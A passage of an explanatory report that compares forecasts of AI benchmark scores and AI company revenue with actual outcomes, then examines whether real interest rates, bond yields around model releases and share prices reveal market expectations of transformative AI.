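| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $13–19 billion | $30.4 billion |

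Trend extrapolation was slightly more accurate on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, while the respondents were much more accurate on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench trend came from simple agent setups, which put extrapolation at a disadvantage there. With three benchmarks, neither method is clearly better.

Epoch AI found from some respondents' explanations that extra information had sometimes misled them. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest dangerous hacking abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, they argued that companies were training their models to do well on that test. Epoch AI considers this argument broadly correct, but it contributed to a forecast that was too high.

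The revenue forecast was too low even though many respondents extrapolated exponential growth, at two to three times a year. The starting value of $4.7 billion was also out of date, because it was based on OpenAI's revenue from August. The trend forecast in the table applies the same growth rates to Epoch AI's corrected figure of $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, which no trend model with the usual growth rate would have predicted.

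The respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Those who expected very advanced AI before 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

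The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift. The forecasts cannot receive final scores until the year ends.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Some forecasters distrusted exponential growth. Forecasters in the XPT estimated how much less computation it would take to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a famous model from 2012. Researchers had cut the amount 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of 72% a year. One team objected that such growth was "often very hard to sustain" and usually returned to the mean. The superforecasters' range implied gains of only 23–58% a year.

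But a general dislike of fast growth can't explain why the same people expected far too much carbon removal, or why respondents in 2025 expected revenue to double or triple and were still too low. The forecasts were often close to a plausible trend for one or two years and flattened afterwards. The XPT superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years after 2024, or 9% growth a year. LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon show a similar slowdown.

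Allowing for a slowdown was reasonable in 2022. OpenAI's earlier trend would soon have required more money than any technology company had, and actual spending had already fallen far below it. The teams also cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google and a shortage of training data. These were leading indicators of a kind, and hyperscalers' capital spending did dip in 2023. But anyone who expected the dip to last would have failed to predict the boom that began the next year. Investment analysts made a similar mistake when they expected growth to return towards its average.

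Ambiguous questions explain less of the error. Some respondents may have forecast AI companies' total revenue in 2025 instead of their annualised revenue at the end of the year. Epoch AI checked 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full-year total. The survey also supplied an annualised starting value, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate would have forecast the right quantity.

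In other cases, the wording could change the result. The image-classifier question relied on a public table that OpenAI had not updated since 2019, so someone who predicted no recorded improvement could be right even if the technology improved. The MATH contest excluded calculators and similar tools, so GPT-4's score of 84.3%, which it achieved by running code, did not count. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noticed that its report presented expected shares of panellists' votes as probabilities, and the institute corrected the wording.

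### Forecasts made during a boom

Nearly all of these AI questions cover 2021 to 2026, when capabilities and spending grew quickly. Such a period favours methods that extrapolate growth over those that allow for a slowdown, even if a careful forecaster should have given a slowdown a substantial chance. If AI had stalled after 2022, the superforecasters' caution would have looked like good judgement, as it did for carbon removal.

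The number of questions also overstates the evidence, because a few strong models set the records on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

LEAP's early results also overrepresent forecasts that were too low. If a record passes the 2030 forecast in 2025, the institute can report the miss immediately. But no one can show that a forecast was too high until its date arrives, because the record could still catch up. The count will be fairer once the 2030 questions resolve.

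## Interest rates and share prices as signs of when advanced AI will arrive

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to forecast when "transformative" AI will arrive, because investors risk money on their predictions, while people who answer surveys about AI usually risk little by being wrong. They argue that real rates would be much higher if investors expected that AI would soon either raise world economic growth above 30% a year or cause human extinction.

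### Why real rates should rise

People who expect to be much richer in ten years save less now, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. Expecting to die before then also gives people less reason to save. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

The consumption Euler equation makes this precise. Someone who saves one unit of consumption gives up its value today and gets back $1+r$ units next year, where $r$ is the real interest rate. At the best level of saving, the loss equals the expected gain:

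$$u'(C_t) = \beta s\,(1+r)\,E[u'(C_{t+1})].$$

Here $u'(C)$ is the value of a little extra consumption, which falls as consumption $C$ rises. The factor $\beta$ reflects impatience, $s$ is the chance of surviving the year, and $E$ takes the average over possible outcomes. If $u'(C)=C^{-1/\sigma}$ and consumption grows at a known rate $g$, taking logarithms gives approximately

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma} + \delta,$$

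where $\rho$ is the rate of impatience and $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If it is low, they want steady consumption, and expected growth raises the real rate more. Uncertainty about growth works in the other direction, because people save more as a precaution.

Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and $\sigma$ at 1. The real interest rate is then 2% if the economy grows 1% a year and 31% if it grows 30%. With 1% growth, a 10% yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate from 2% to about 12%.

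These examples assume that investors are certain about the future. Suppose instead that they expect 2% growth for seven years, followed by some chance of 30% growth in years eight to ten. The price of a ten-year bond is then the probability-weighted average of its prices with and without the boom.

| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% |

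A 10% chance of extinction within the ten years would add about one percentage point to the real interest rate. So if the theory is right, a low real rate is strong evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI within the decade. It is much weaker evidence about whether they see a 10% chance, because real rates often move by half a point or a point for other reasons.

### Real rates and growth in the past

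Chow and colleagues compared real rates with later economic growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so they did not have to estimate expected inflation. Their data start between 1985 and 1999, depending on the country, and end in 2022. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. But the periods overlap heavily and the four economies tend to grow together, so the data contain few independent observations.

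They also used professional forecasts from 89 countries. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher, and expected growth explained 21–27% of the variation in rates. In the larger sample, where they had to subtract forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the real rate was only 0.19 points higher, and expected growth explained only 1% of the variation. Changes in expected growth were also positively correlated with changes in real rates, but never explained more than 10% of their variation.

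The link therefore exists but is weak. The evidence for it also comes from economies growing at ordinary rates, so applying it to 30% growth extrapolates far beyond the data. For extinction risk, the evidence is about individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for a more direct link between AI and interest rates. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

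Long-term yields fell around the release of AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too. The decline began before the release dates, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To check whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the result was significant at the 5% level for windows of 15 trading days on either side of each date (p = 0.04) but not for windows of 30 (p = 0.13).

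They also sorted the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that seemed to be good news about AI progress. This pattern held when any one release was removed, but removing certain pairs or trios made it insignificant.

Faster AI progress therefore went with lower yields, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations:

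- Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth, or of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. In a simple model, each release would have cut expected growth by 0.05 points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi consider this surprisingly large.
- AI may enrich shareholders while reducing the future wages of the people whose saving determines bond prices. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the results of such a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero.
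- Wealthy households save a large share of what they gain from AI, which increases the supply of savings.
- Faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households compete to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could push interest rates up well in advance. The later model gives the opposite result. Without knowing which model is right, a forecaster who sees yields fall can't tell whether investors expect more or less from AI.

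Whether yields rise or fall also depends on which releases count as AI news. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones. The total effect of AI news may therefore be smaller than the effect of closed-model releases alone.

### Public debt, central banks and borrowing for AI

Many things other than AI move yields. On 1 December 2026, the ten-year US yield rose by 0.13 percentage points as oil prices jumped, according to RTTNews' *Ten-Year Treasury Yield Spikes Back Above 5%* (2026). That one-day rise is about as large as the average change Andrews and Farboodi found over 60 trading days.

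Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, criticise such long windows for including unrelated news. They used three-day windows to study the long-run real rate investors expect, which they estimated from bond prices with four models. On average, the estimated rate rose 1.16 percentage points between its low in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

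| Days included | Change in the long-run real rate |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 points |
| Around 52 news events about public debt | +0.23 points |
| Around 26 AI releases | −0.28 points |
| Around meetings of the US central bank | −0.23 points |

None of the three kinds of news explains most of the rise. Investors may absorb such news gradually, and short windows would then miss much of its effect. Still, a forecaster can't safely attribute the next one-point rise to AI if economists can't explain this one afterwards.

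Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, which would raise the long-run real rate. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will lower costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

AI can also push interest rates up through borrowing, even if nobody expects transformative AI. A company that borrows to build a data centre may expect only a few years of good profits. *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), a German market report, cites an estimate from the rating agency Fitch that American non-financial companies with good credit ratings issued about 940 billion dollars of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, a third more than a year earlier.

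Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% a year would affect rates so strongly that these other influences would hardly matter. This argument holds if investors are confident that such growth is coming, but not if they give it a 10% chance. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) reports that in the 1990s boom, output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, compared with 1.7% before. The ten-year real yield peaked at 4.41% in January 2000, so even a real yield above 4% could reflect no more than an ordinary technology boom.

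### Do enough investors bet on AI timing?

An investor who expects transformative AI by 2035 could borrow long-term bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply. This bet could lose money for years, and an investor who expects AI to cause human extinction would have little time to enjoy the profit. If few traders are willing to make the bet, bond prices may be a weak sign of when transformative AI will arrive.

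The main reply is that a trader who bets on higher yields doesn't have to wait for advanced AI to arrive. If other investors come to expect it too, yields rise and the bet pays off immediately. For a 30-year bond that pays no interest before maturity, a rise of one percentage point in yield cuts the price by 26%. Yields can rise even if ordinary households don't foresee advanced AI, as long as professional investors do. But the trader's profit still depends on other investors changing their minds in time.

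When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They took this to mean that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. Rates alone can't show which is true. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect transformative AI soon could reasonably see low rates as a chance to make money, while someone without such reasons should probably move their forecast later.

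### What share prices add

A company's share price is the value today of its future profits, discounted at an interest rate that also depends on growth. If AI raises both the profits and the discount rate, the price can move either way. For the average company, suppose payments to shareholders grow at the same rate $g$ as the economy. Leaving out risk, the price is

$$P = \frac{D}{r-g} = \frac{D}{\rho + g(1/\sigma - 1)},$$

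where $D$ is next year's payment. With impatience of 3% and $\sigma$ of 0.5, a rise in growth from 2% to 4% cuts the price from 20 times the payment to 14 times. With $\sigma$ of 2, the same news doubles it, from 50 times to 100 times. Economists disagree about whether $\sigma$ is above or below 1, so they can't say which way good news about growth should move the stock market as a whole.

An AI company's profits could grow much faster than the economy, which makes a higher share price more likely. But Chow and colleagues point out that the profits may go to a company without publicly traded shares, or a government may take over whoever builds transformative AI. Extinction would make all shares worthless, so fear of it lowers share prices while raising real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern in the American stock market or Nvidia's shares around AI releases.

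The discount rate also makes the sell-off of autumn 2026 harder to interpret, because real yields were rising at the time. A one-percentage-point rise in the discount rate cuts the present value of a profit due in 15 years by 14%, even if investors expect the same profit on the same date. The fall in technology shares is therefore poor evidence that investors now expect advanced AI to arrive later.

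### Real yields in late 2026

Long-term real yields are no longer low. On 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.90%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to the German report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). The same bonds had sold at 2.44% in July. By 23 November the real yield was 2.78% for ten years and 3.19% for thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year.

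In the ten-year example, a one-point rise would result if investors went from seeing no chance of an AI boom to seeing a 17% chance. But there are more ordinary explanations. Inflation was 3.8% in October, and in late November investors saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate in December.

Converting the level of the yield into a growth forecast is also imprecise. With Chow and colleagues' values for impatience and $\sigma$, a real rate of 2.78% implies growth of 1.8% a year. The line they fitted to past real rates and later growth gave 2.6% for the United States at the end of 2022, when the real rate was 1.6%, and would now give a little under 4%. They warned against taking such figures seriously. Both current estimates are far below 30%, so on their theory investors still don't think transformative AI is likely within ten years.

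### Comparing yields with a capability trend

None of these studies tests out of sample whether yields or share prices predict AI progress better than a capability trend does. Chow and colleagues compare real rates with economic growth, not with what AI can do. Andrews and Farboodi, like Christensen and Rudebusch, study how bond prices moved around past events.

A suitable backtest would forecast METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index a year ahead, first from its own trend and then with the latest change in real yields added. Only four separate one-year periods have passed since the release of ChatGPT, and a forecaster at the start of the first had no earlier AI releases from which to estimate even the direction of the effect. Stock and Watson also found that asset-price indicators are unstable, which is another reason to expect unreliable results.

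Over the past year, real yields rose by about one percentage point while the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. The rise fits Chow and colleagues' theory but not the pattern around AI releases, and the Federal Reserve could account for much of it. Even a perfect forecast of economic growth would not show when coding will be automated, since an AI company could automate its programming years before the rest of the economy grew faster.
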